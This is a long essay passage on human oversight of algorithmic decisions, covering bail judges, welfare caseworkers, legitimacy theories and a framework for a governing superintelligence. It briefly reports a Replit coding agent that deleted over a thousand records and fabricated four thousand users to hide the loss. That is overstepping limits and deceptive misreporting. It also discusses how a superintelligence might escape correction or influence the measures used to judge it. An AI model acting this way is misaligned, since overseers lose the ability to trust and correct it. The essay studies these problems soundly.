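In an older example of near-total agreement, Polish job centres used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups with different access to help. Clerks could change the result, but early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the government's plan to scrap the system. Most clerks lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

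The clerks disagreed with the software more than the official statistics suggest, although they left its result unchanged in 99% of cases. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that clerks were critical of the software but reluctant to override it, and that some worked around it instead of openly correcting it. The statistics may therefore also understate how much the clerks influenced what happened to people.

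Meanwhile, governments were writing human approval into their rules for algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 such policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, fourteen stressed the official's discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

Green argued that these policies give people a job they cannot reliably do. The best-documented reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and examine its output less closely. A person may miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

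Green also objected that the policies let an agency answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who has the last word, instead of defending the algorithm itself. He proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned human check works, and get public approval before they start.

Newer research suggests that officials do not always defer to algorithms. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine Generated Risk Scores*, found that caseworkers were unlikely to change their decisions to match a risk score. The caseworkers attributed the differences between their decisions and the scores to the algorithm's lack of context and its heavy reliance on historical data and particular risk factors, which they considered excessive. They did not object to such tools on principle.

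Judges seem even less inclined to defer. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research, mostly from the United States, on software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. They found that judges often overrode the software's recommendations, which had at most modest effects on decisions, and they found no sign that judges relied on the scores too much. In Virginia, the recommendations' influence declined over time.

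Automation bias depends heavily on the job. A judge hears the parties and has clear authority to disagree with a recommendation. A Polish clerk had a queue to work through and a supervisor to answer to, and the benefits caseworker's position is closest to the clerk's. A programmer who approves a coding agent's commands has more authority than the clerk but may face hundreds of requests a day.

### Do their refusals improve decisions?

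An official who overrides the software is at least making a decision, but the override may not leave people better off. The most detailed evidence on whether it does comes from bail hearings.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who see a risk score and can depart from its recommendation. By law, judges there must consider only whether a defendant is likely to miss court or be arrested again. Researchers can therefore score the decisions by whether defendants do either, but only for those released, since nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done. Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes by using the court's almost random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom release far more people than others. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the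 same release rate, so that leniency itself did not count for or against a judge.

Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of facts it did not have. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to detain low-risk people. The two groups did not differ in years on the bench, but the better judges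 were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that appears to have found the opposite. The judge saw a risk assessment in some bail cases, chosen at random, but not in others. The judge's decisions differed from the assessment's recommendations in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in about 25% when the judge had. The judge therefore paid some attention to the advice, but it did not make the decisions more accurate. Following the recommendation every time would have produced more errors than leaving the judge to decide, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

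The two results may differ partly because the Dane County judge was more lenient than the software. In cases decided without the assessment, the software recommended cash bail 36% of the time, and the judge imposed it 25% of the time. Most defendants do not go on to offend, so a harsher decision-maker will usually make more mistakes if a needless bail order counts the same as a missed offence. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference in leniency by holding the release rate fixed, and found that most of the mid-Atlantic judges were worse than software at choosing whom to release. The studies also involved different tools and courts, so neither gives a general rate at which judges improve on software.

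*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) examines a setting closer to the benefits agency, Sweden's national employment service. An algorithm there predicts how likely each jobseeker is to find work and recommends support programmes for those with the poorest prospects, but caseworkers can depart from the recommendation. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm at directing help to the people most at risk of staying unemployed, and employment fell as caseworkers departed from its recommendations more often.

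Caseworkers have to record why they turn down a recommended programme, so Rambjer could look further into their reasons. When they wrote that the person would probably find work anyway, they were right more often than chance would predict. Poor forecasting therefore doesn't explain everything, and Rambjer concludes that many caseworkers were pursuing their own aims. One effect was that caseworkers shifted places towards native Swedes and away from immigrants, whom the algorithm recommended for programmes more often than their prospects as a group justified. Employment then fell among natives and did not change among immigrants. These caseworkers made the decisions themselves, and the results were worse by both of the service's official aims.

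Earlier American studies show that judges' discretion can add bias or reduce it. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), an account of judicial resistance to risk scores, describes how Kentucky judges ignored lenient recommendations for Black defendants more often than for similar white defendants, which widened the racial gap in releases. In Virginia, the recommended sentences would have been harsher on young people, but judges reduced this effect by not following them.

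### What a real review requires

A person who gives final approval needs enough time to examine each case. A caseworker who receives 200 recommendations in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, which may not be enough to find out whose wages a tax record shows. An agency can fix this by hiring more people or by sending fewer cases for review. If it sends fewer, the person or system that selects those cases is also a judge, because nobody reviews the rest.

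The approver also needs the right information, which is often more than a description of the next step. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes an investor who was building a product with a coding agent from Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and invented four thousand users to cover the loss. Huang argues that each operation looked plausible individually and that the system never checked whether the whole sequence was what the investor wanted. Someone could approve forty-seven operations in a row without approving the result. Huang points to tools that first have the user approve the end state they want, so that they can compare later steps with it.

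Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, observes that the final reviewer sees outputs after other people have chosen the objectives, the data and the trade-offs. The caseworker can compare dates of birth, but she cannot tell from a single file that the agency has tuned the proposer to flag twice as many people as last year.

*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance on AI only under certain conditions, chiefly when following the explanation takes less effort than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to check. If the caseworker has to read six pages to verify one recommendation, she may accept it without checking.

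Competence is harder to secure than time or information, since the bail research suggests that most trained professionals override badly and that experience does not predict who will do it well. An agency could instead give the power to override to people whose records show they have used it well. Even so, an official who judged well when the software arrived may no longer do so two years later. In Spatola's own research, systems that gave direct answers made people rely on them more over time, and those people were less able to spot even obvious errors when the guidance was later wrong.

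Finally, the approver must have the authority to refuse and must not suffer for using it. The Polish clerks could reject the result but were afraid of what would happen if they did. Incentives can also be subtler. The economist Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Her results fit the idea that judges faced less serious consequences for mistakes when they could share the blame with the algorithm. An official who can share blame this way has a reason to agree even when she has doubts. The agency could reduce this pressure by treating a wrongful approval as seriously as a wrongful refusal when it assesses her work.

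Green doubts that conditions like these would be enough. American judges have long had the power to override risk scores, and he finds that they mostly used it in harmful ways. He thinks the other usual requirements for "meaningful" oversight, such as understanding how the algorithm works, are either unlikely to help or very hard to meet. His evidence shows that authority alone fails, but it is weaker on what happens when all the conditions hold together, because few of the studies tested that. Spatola recommends testing whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system, and a planted-error test repeated every few months would do that.

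### Making sure the approver understands

The AI researcher John Schulman has proposed making the AI responsible for the quality of the approval it gets. In his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, he considers a future in which AI systems outperform people at almost every job and companies have strong reasons to let them run things. He suggests training these systems to ask a person before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone.

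For approval to count, the person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits, not just click "OK". The AI would have to make sure of this, perhaps by teaching the approver the necessary background and then giving a quiz. At the benefits agency, the proposer might explain how the income rules work, show the caseworker the wages it found, and ask her what the claimant would lose if the payment stopped. If she could not answer, the proposer would have to try again or leave the payment alone.

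Schulman thinks developers could start requiring human approval now, because it would already protect people whose AI assistants can spend their money or hand over their passwords. He also calls the idea deeply flawed. Companies would want to drop the requirement because it slows work down. His more serious worry is that regulators would be pressured to use it to protect jobs. New York's subway trains, he says, still carry conductors because their union lobbied for it.

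The proposal addresses approvers who don't read what they approve, a problem most rules about human oversight ignore. But a quiz set by the proposer tests whether the approver has understood the proposer's account, and that account may be wrong. The caseworker could answer every question about the undeclared wages correctly and still not know that another woman earned them. A separate system could write the quiz from the original records, or the agency could occasionally plant a false explanation to see whether the caseworker objects.

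Schulman also wants the model to enforce the limit. If it mistook a consequential action for a minor one, it would not request approval, so the scheme would still need an independent check before actions that everyone agrees are serious.

### Reasons other than accuracy

Albert and Brown (2024), in *Beyond the Iudex Threshold*, argue that human oversight should serve as the machine's conscience, a case that doesn't rest on accuracy. Systems that learn will make judgments their makers did not intend, and nobody can write down in advance every rule that might apply to them. People also decide whether and how far to follow a rule. They sometimes show mercy, and the law deliberately leaves judges room to do so. On this view, a machine doesn't understand the social norms that guide such choices. Albert and Brown don't want a person behind every decision, and they think self-driving cars, for example,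 will need little oversight.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) distinguishes a practical reason for leaving the decision to a person from a moral one. The practical reason is that a person can step in when the data contain an error or the case is unusual. Research on overrides partially supports this so far, since only a minority of judges improve on the software in this way. The moral reason is that people may regard a decision a human made about their particular case as better in itself and more legitimate than the output of a rule.

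The moral argument still depends on the factual assumption that humans decide each case individually, which may be less true than it looks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a bail experiment in which a rule using only two factors best predicted the choices of about three quarters of participants. Mercy can also be uneven, as the Kentucky judges showed. Someone who defends discretion because it allows for compassion has to accept some responsibility for who receives that compassion.

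Even so, no study of accuracy could settle the moral question. The bail researchers could score judges because the law gave the judges one outcome to predict. Suppose instead that a claimant did hide her wages but spent them on medicine for her child, and the caseworker lets the payment run for another month. Under the income rule, this is a false block, but Albert and Brown might consider it exactly what the caseworker is there to do. To score such cases, researchers would have to assume that one side of the argument is right.

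The evidence also cannot determine how many extra mistakes we should accept to have a person decide. If software wrongly stopped 20 payments in every 1,000 and caseworkers wrongly stopped 30, ten more people would lose their money so that a person could decide all 1,000 cases. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is fair, and the ten may well see it differently from the rest. But if the caseworkers approve files without reading them, the ten lose their money even though no person has really decided any of the cases.

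## What would make a judge's final verdicts legitimate?

Suppose the benefits agency adopts a software judge that wrongly stops 5 payments in every 1,000, while its caseworkers wrongly stop 30. The agency proposes to make the software's verdicts final, with no appeal to the tribunal. Nobody has shown such an advantage in benefit decisions, but models already apply clear legal rules more consistently than judges do, so the possibility is worth taking seriously. Would its lower error rate give the software, or the agency running it, the right to decide who keeps the allowance?

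Philosophers have debated a similar question since Plato proposed that the wisest should rule. Some think good results can justify power over other people. Others think the people subject to that power must also have authorised it, be able to accept the reasons for it, or have a way to challenge it.

### Authority as a service

The philosopher Joseph Raz offered the account most favourable to an accurate judge. Under his "service conception", an authority is legitimate over you if obeying it helps you act on the reasons you already have better than relying on your own judgment would. For example, someone who wants to recover from an infection does better to take the dose a pharmacist sets than to guess. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers this the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI that governs, because people need only be able to assess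 the authority's record, not understand how it reasons.

At the benefits agency, the argument best supports the software's authority over the caseworker. Her job gives her reasons to pay people who qualify and to stop paying those who don't, and she would act on those reasons better by deferring to a judge that makes a sixth as many wrongful stops, provided it doesn't also miss more fraud. The argument is weaker for the claimant. She may have a reason to take only what she is owed, but if the verdict is based on another woman's wages, obeying it doesn't help her act on that reason or any other she has.

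Raz thought the argument didn't apply to matters on which it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he also distinguished great mistakes from clear ones. A long sum may be wrong by thousands without anyone noticing, while a trivial slip may be obvious at a glance. He left open whether an authority's clear mistakes are binding, but pointed out that the authority could still do its job if they weren't. Two different dates of birth are a clear mistake. The tribunal can spot it without redoing the judge's work, so reopening such cases would lose little of the software's advantage.

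Finality also weakens the evidence this argument depends on. The agency knows the software's error rate, 5 cases in 1,000, only because someone re-examined its verdicts. If appeals end and nobody else checks the verdicts, that figure will soon be out of date, because the software and the claimants will have changed. The agency could audit a random sample instead, but then it would sometimes find a wrongful stop and have to leave it in place. Raz's conception can justify making a very accurate judge's verdicts binding, but it gives much weaker support for making them final.

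### What makes the expert the boss?

The political philosopher David Estlund thinks it is a fallacy to infer authority from expertise. He wrote in *Democratic Authority* (2008), "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietician isn't entitled to control what you eat, even if she knows exactly which meals would add ten years to your life.

Estlund holds that political power needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. A group that seems wise may have biases that nobody has identified yet. The same objection applies to the agency's accuracy figure. Someone had to decide which verdicts counted as errors and whose records to check them against. If the tax records are less reliable for people with several part-time jobs, those people can reasonably object to a test that treats the records as correct.

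The objection shows only that accuracy isn't enough. Accuracy still matters, since a judge that got half its cases wrong would hardly have a better claim to decide. The objection also gives no reason to prefer the caseworker, because her authority to rule on a stranger's income comes from an office that the law created, not from being human. Perhaps a legislature could give that office to software.

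Mei and Broyde (2025) argue in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* that software governs people when it allocates welfare or processes immigration claims, even though officials call it a tool. This makes authorisation the central issue for them, and they hold that the people must lawfully delegate the power through representative institutions. They also argue that local bodies such as tenant councils and tribal governments should be able to refuse a system within their own domain, and that individuals should keep a right to resist systems that intrude on conscience. On this view, the agency could not make its software a final judge by signing a contract with a developer.

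If an elected parliament appointed the software, that would answer Estlund's question about what makes it boss. But the answer is weak, because a parliament could also authorise a judge that tosses a coin. Mei and Broyde's right of resistance requires only a credible threat of interference, not actual harm, and an agency might struggle to run any common system if enough people invoked it. Mei and Broyde also criticise European regulators for treating local values as universal, yet derive their own principles from early modern Reformed political thought. They reply in effect that American constitutional law already contains the same logic, which helps their case more in the United States than elsewhere.

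### Reasons that citizens can accept

John Rawls thought that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and that officials should justify its use with reasons accessible to everyone, which he called "public reason". For example, a claimant who is told "You earned 620 a month and did not declare it" can assess that reason and answer that the wages belong to someone else, but she can't assess or answer a bare score of 0.93.

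Rawls aimed this demand at constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, so a defender of the software could argue that it doesn't apply to individual payments. On this view, Parliament has already debated the income rule in public, and the judge only applies it. That argument works when the rule settles the case. But suppose a claimant's brother gives her 600 a month for looking after his children, and it's unclear under the rule whether the money counts as wages. A judge whose verdicts are final then decides what the rule means for everyone in her position. Its reasons become part of the law in practice, which makes the case for publishing them much stronger.

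In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher applied an argument modelled on Estlund's to rule by algorithm, which he called "algocracy". He warned that public decisions, however good, could lose legitimacy if they come from systems that people can neither follow nor take part in. One response is to keep algorithms out of public decisions, which gives up whatever they do well. Another is to accommodate them while trying to keep people meaningfully involved. Danaher doubted that either would succeed without sacrificing other things we value.

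His pessimism is more persuasive for some decisions than for others. Few people take part in deciding their neighbours' benefit claims now, and hardly anyone thinks those decisions illegitimate for that reason. Voters can choose the people who write the income rule, and a claimant can argue her own case. Software threatens this arrangement if claimants can no longer argue their cases, or if its workings are so obscure that voters can't tell what rule it is applying. The agency could prevent both problems without sending every file to a human judge.

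### Power that nobody can contest

Philip Pettit holds that a person is unfree if someone else has the uncontrolled capacity to interfere in her life, even if they never use it. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may do as he likes today, but he depends on the master's goodwill to do so tomorrow. Pettit argues that state power avoids this kind of domination only when citizens share control over it equally.

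Accuracy does nothing to meet this demand. A claimant who receives the correct verdict every month for ten years is still at someone's mercy if she could do nothing about a wrong one. It is less clear who that is, but the officials who write the program's instructions and the company that can replace its model may be better candidates than the program, which has no aims of its own. Without appeals, no claimant could challenge the effect of their changes.

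Pettit's argument therefore counts more against the agency's decision to end appeals than against its decision to use software, because a caseworker whose word was final would dominate claimants too. The argument doesn't require endless appeals, since citizens can control a system as a whole without being able to reopen every case forever. But claimants would need more control than a vote every four years gives them, because a majority that never claims benefits may not care how the judge treats those who do.

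### Six conditions for an AI that governs

Rost combines these theories with research on public institutions and AI safety to arrive at six conditions that any AI in a governing role would have to meet. Rost first tests each condition on an existing institution, then applies all six to an imagined superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person or institution across a wide range of government work.

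| Condition | What it requires | Existing institution | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible claim to rule that goes beyond superior ability | Risk scores in US sentencing | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Open reasoning, answers to a competent body, and sanctions | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it, limit it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress, though this is disputed |
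| Non-domination | The governed can contest and control it | European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It handles only what lower levels cannot, and its remit stays limited | National parliaments' checks on EU laws | Fails, but better design might repair it |
| Resilience | One failure does not bring down the rest | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design might repair it |

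Rost imagines a fairly favourable case, in which the superintelligence at least tries to do its job. A constitution confines it to one domain, such as checking compliance with treaties, and lower levels of government keep control of everything else. Human institutions can suspend or replace it, and they must renew its mandate periodically. Formally, its verdicts are binding but not final. But Rost argues that a formal power to overrule is of little use to people who lack the practical capacity to use it, so the verdicts could become final in effect.

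Legitimacy fails if a judge's reasoning is incomprehensible rather than just opaque. Reasoning is opaque when people lack the tools to see it, which engineers may be able to fix. If it is incomprehensible, people couldn't follow it even if they could see every step. A diligent reader can work through a human judge's difficult 200-page opinion because reader and judge think in broadly the same way. Rost expects a superintelligence to lack this "cognitive comparability" with the people it governs, so it couldn't give them reasons that are accessible in Rawls's sense. Raz's test also becomes harder to apply, because the AI might change the world so much that nobody could say how things would have gone without it, and it could anticipate and influence the measures people used to judge its record.

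Non-domination fails because the AI's uncontrolled power comes from the gap in ability between it and people. The usual remedies for a dominating institution are to narrow its mandate or replace the people in charge, but neither would close that gap.

Subsidiarity fails more gradually. Legislatures that see the AI do well in one domain may lawfully give it others, one after another. In a pandemic or a financial crash, it might exceed its mandate with such good results that people approve afterwards. And since real problems usually span several domains, there would always be an argument for extending its remit. Resilience fails because everything depends on a single system.

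Rost thinks institutions might fix these last two problems. Several AI systems with different objectives could check one another, and an independent body could enforce the limits of the mandate. These problems are difficult but familiar. But Rost doubts that anyone knows what a solution to the problems of legitimacy and non-domination would look like. Political theory has no account of what it means to justify a decision to people who cannot follow the justification, or for people to contest a ruler who outperforms them at everything, including argument.

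Rost's framework lists accountability as dependent on technical progress, though Rost acknowledges that this classification is open to dispute. A central bank can be secretive about its reasoning and still have to answer to legislators, who can replace its leaders, so one form of accountability makes up for weakness in another. Rost argues that with a superintelligence, all forms of accountability would weaken together, because each relies on someone being able to evaluate what the AI did. This sounds like a structural failure, and Rost concedes that the framework's label may understate the problem.

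Critics could also say that Rost rigged the result by taking conditions from democratic theory and applying them to a ruler nobody can understand. Rost answers that the same conditions give mixed results for existing institutions, which a rigged test would not. This shows that the framework can distinguish between institutions, but incomprehensibility is still almost built into the imagined case. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a vastly superior judge might find the one misfiled tax record among millions and then show it to the tribunal. Rost expects an AI restricted to humanly understandable reasons to lose its advantage, which is more plausible for forecasts about a whole economy than for a case of mistaken identity.

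### What applies to present systems

Rost's negative result concerns superintelligent authority, and no benefits agency has a superintelligent judge. The tribunal in the example needs only two dates of birth to see that the software was wrong. As long as people can evaluate verdicts this way, the failures that call for new theory don't arise, and the result doesn't prove that today's software can never judge legitimately.

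In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, but required warnings about its limitations and did not let it determine a sentence. As Rost points out, COMPAS is a simple statistical model, and its workings were secret only because its developer claimed them as a trade secret. Disclosure would have made them open to inspection, but the court could not compel it. An agency that wants its verdicts to be open to challenge would do better to secure disclosure in the purchase contract.

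Rost also expects checks to fail together wherever AI systems improve faster than the tools for understanding them. At the agency, this could happen even without a large gap in ability. If the tribunal, the auditor and a parliamentary committee all learn about a case from the software's explanation, one false explanation misleads all three. Giving each of them the original records would make the checks independent again. Volume can have a similar effect, since a person who could understand any one of 40,000 verdicts in a day may still not know what the system is doing overall.

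A judge's mandate can also grow gradually without superintelligence. A judge that does well on cases of undeclared wages is an obvious candidate to decide housing support next year and disability assessments the year after. Parliament might approve each extension for good reasons without ever deciding whether one judge should control a household's entire income.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

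Nothing so far rules out a software judge that parliament has authorised, that gives reasons people can check and that allows appeals. Some people believe a claimant would still be entitled to have a human decide. Several legal systems give people a right to human review in certain cases, but the moral claim does not depend on those laws.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considered four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the worry that machine decisions are not reasoned or individual enough, and harmful effects on others. He concluded that none of them supports a general right to a human decision, and proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. He also criticized human judging. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*,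 quote his remark that human judicial discretion has had "dismaying and socially destructive effects".

Huq's doubts are strongest against the claim that human judgment is more accurate, since the research on bail and job programmes found that most officials made predictions worse when they overrode them. But his substitute may leave a gap. In the usual statistical sense, a judge is well calibrated if, among claimants it considers 90% likely to have hidden wages, about 90% did. The woman with the wrong tax record is in the other 10%, and good calibration doesn't help her. She needs someone, or something, to look at her case again. That is a strong reason for a right of correction, but it doesn't show that a human must do the correcting.

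Her interest in taking part is harder to set aside. The legal theorist Lon Fuller held that adjudication is distinctive because it lets people participate by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. Jeremy Waldron adds that this respects them as people with their own view of how the law applies to them. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia observe that if machines cannot respond to reasons, then automated adjudication is a contradiction in terms on Fuller's account. Current models do change their answers in response to good arguments, and sometimes bad ones. Whether this amounts to responding to reasons is a dispute about minds, which benefits agencies will not settle.

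In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend human judgment on grounds that would hold even if machines became better at it. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should themselves be open to judgment, so that the two could in some meaningful sense swap places. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft knows that a jury might one day try her, which makes the verdict a form of self-government. Software can't be put on trial, and it wouldn't meet this standard unless it could be.

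The argument identifies something that greater accuracy would not provide, but it proves less than it first appears to. A judge with a secure salary and a good pension is unlikely to claim the allowance, so the reversal can be rather theoretical even between people. The argument also doesn't support a caseworker who approves every file unread, since she never puts herself in the claimant's place. Following it would, in this case, mean 25 more wrongful stops for every 1,000 payments. Equality between judge and judged may matter a great deal when someone faces prison, but less when they face a parking fine. The agency might also preserve some of this equality by leaving routine cases to software and letting a panel of ordinary citizens hear appeals.

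### How people see machine judges

Experiments can measure perceived legitimacy, but not the right to decide. Chen and colleagues ran two experiments on how fair people consider human and machine judges. In one, run in September 2020, 1,710 people, sampled to be representative of the US population, each read a story about a man seeking a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge or a shorter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version. The experiment varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could trace how the decision was reached. The stories described both kinds of judge as highly competent.

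Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. On average, they scored the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. This gap did not differ significantly between the three cases, which is surprising because checking a lens for a smudge seems better suited to a machine than sentencing someone for manslaughter.

A hearing added about 0.30 points, and so did an interpretable decision. The hearing before the algorithm was a strange one, in which John talked to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. People still thought it fairer than no hearing. The second experiment, in March 2021, repeated the bail case with 5,086 people to find out whether these features helped a human judge more than a machine. It found no evidence that they did:

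| Change in the bail case | Average effect on fairness rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of no hearing | +0.29 |
| Interpretable instead of uninterpretable decision | +0.30 |

A hearing and an interpretable decision together roughly cancel the algorithm's penalty. An algorithm that offered both scored about the same as a human judge who offered neither, an effect Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". A human judge who offers both still scores higher than the algorithm, so offsetting is most relevant where people get no hearing now, as in many benefit decisions.

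The second experiment also examined why people preferred the human. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. The sense that the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and the sense that John had a voice for only 2%. People evidently doubted the algorithm's accuracy even though the story described it as accurate. Chen and colleagues infer that the gap could shrink, or even reverse, as algorithms build a record of good performance. That inference relies on strong statistical assumptions, though, because the experiment randomly assigned the type of judge but not people's beliefs about it. Participants were also judging a stranger's treatment, so his voice may have seemed less important to them than their own would.

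*Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* reports a survey experiment in which people found AI in court more acceptable if it always gave the same output for the same input, and also if it could understand the feelings and motives of those involved. They apparently want a judge who never makes exceptions but understands why someone might deserve one. Although people commonly prefer human judges, *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* cites an experiment in which 958 Dutch people rated automated decisions as more useful than those of human experts in some important judicial matters.

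### Even a brief human review reassures people

The agency might let software recommend a decision and have a person approve it. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested this arrangement in two experiments in which 7,651 people assessed decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. According to NJB's seminar announcement, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, the human's review was thorough in some versions and brief in others.

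Even minimal human review eliminated the fairness gap. Chen and colleagues warn that this could allow "human-washing," in which a token human makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Many of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command, so an agency could realistically satisfy the public with review that protects almost nobody.

*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), a smaller online experiment with 264 participants, supports the same conclusion. Participants rated decisions by an AI judge as significantly less fair than those by a human judge, both in procedure and in how the judge treated those involved. They rated joint decisions by a human and an AI much like purely human ones.

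Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, found less support for the combination. Their 1,800 participants generally saw judges who relied on their own expertise as more legitimate than judges who used AI in bail and sentencing. However, they measured perceptions of the judge's legitimacy, whereas the 2026 studies measured perceptions of the decision's fairness. A person might consider a procedure fair enough and still have less respect for a judge who needed software to carry it out.

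Responses also differed by race. In Fine and colleagues' study, Black participants trusted AI-assisted decisions more than White and Hispanic participants did, and considered them fairer. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, human review closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. NJB reports that the gap persisted among Black participants but was significantly smaller than among White participants. Past experience of the courts may explain some of this, since a human judge is less reassuring to someone who expects that judge to be biased. Fine and colleagues cite survey data in which 84% of Black adults said that courts and police treat Black people less fairly than White people.

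### Would better accuracy be enough to win people over?

If people prefer human judges mainly because they think them more accurate, an agency could win acceptance by publishing lower error rates. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested a version of this idea on 1,919 US job seekers, the people a hiring system would judge. Each made eight choices between two hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who decided, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the outset, a human re-review after rejection or an independent bias audit.

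| Change in the hiring system | Rise in the chance that a job seeker chose it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | 28.5 percentage points |
| A human decides, with AI involved | 27.2 |
| Human re-review after rejection | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation available from the outset | 12.9 |
| Explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Having a human decide counted for about as much as preventing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. Offering a re-review had almost the same effect whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. This suggests that people don't value appeals only because they correct mistakes, since the effect should then have been larger when the system made more of them. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance that a change of less than 5 percentage points would be negligible, and the results for appeals, the option of a human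 evaluation and the audit all met that criterion. The result for human involvement did not, but it didn't support the error-correction explanation either.

Wang and colleagues varied the error rate themselves, so their study is better evidence on the role of accuracy than Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's breakdown of the fairness gap. It suggests that people will still want an appeal even if the judge performs better. But the lowest error rate was 10%, so the study can't show how people would feel about a nearly perfect judge. Participants also learned that a re-review was available but not how often it succeeded, and they may have assumed that it worked. The results may also not apply to state benefits, because a rejected job applicant can try another employer but a benefits claimant has nowhere else to apply.

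### Acceptance and the right to decide

Public acceptance alone does not seem enough to make a judge legitimate. If the benefits agency hired someone to glance at each file, the 2026 experiments suggest that the public would consider the procedure about as fair as a human one. But if that person never changed a verdict, the same woman would still lose her allowance because of someone else's wages, and it is hard to see how the glance would have given the agency the right to decide.

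Differences between groups raise a similar problem. Suppose most White claimants accept the arrangement and most Black claimants don't. If acceptance gave the judge the right to decide, the same judge applying the same rule would have authority over some claimants and not others, and the agency could gain authority over more claimants by advertising. Unpopularity doesn't remove the right to decide either. A court may lose the public's confidence because it rightly acquitted a hated defendant for lack of evidence.

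Obedience is even weaker evidence. Mei and Broyde make this point about companies that follow European data protection law outside Europe. Some scholars regard this compliance as an endorsement of European values. But Meta earns roughly a quarter of its revenue in Europe and has paid more than €2.5 billion in fines for breaches, so it has ample reason to comply whatever its executives believe. Similarly, a claimant who doesn't appeal may have accepted the verdict, missed the deadline, or been unable to afford a lawyer.

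For Rawls and Estlund, legitimacy depends on what reasonable people could accept as a justification. Surveys measure what people actually accept, often after reading a few paragraphs about a stranger. The two can differ when people don't know how a system works or have stopped expecting anything better.

Perceptions of fairness still matter. *Fair governance with humans and machines* cites research in which people who saw a procedure as fair were more likely to regard the government's actions as legitimate and to comply with the law. Complaints can also reveal defects, so if claimants keep objecting that nobody listened to them, the agency should check whether that is true. To find out whether claimants accept its judge for good reasons, the agency could first tell them what share of planted errors its caseworkers catch, and then ask whether the procedure is fair.

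## Who answers for a wrong verdict?

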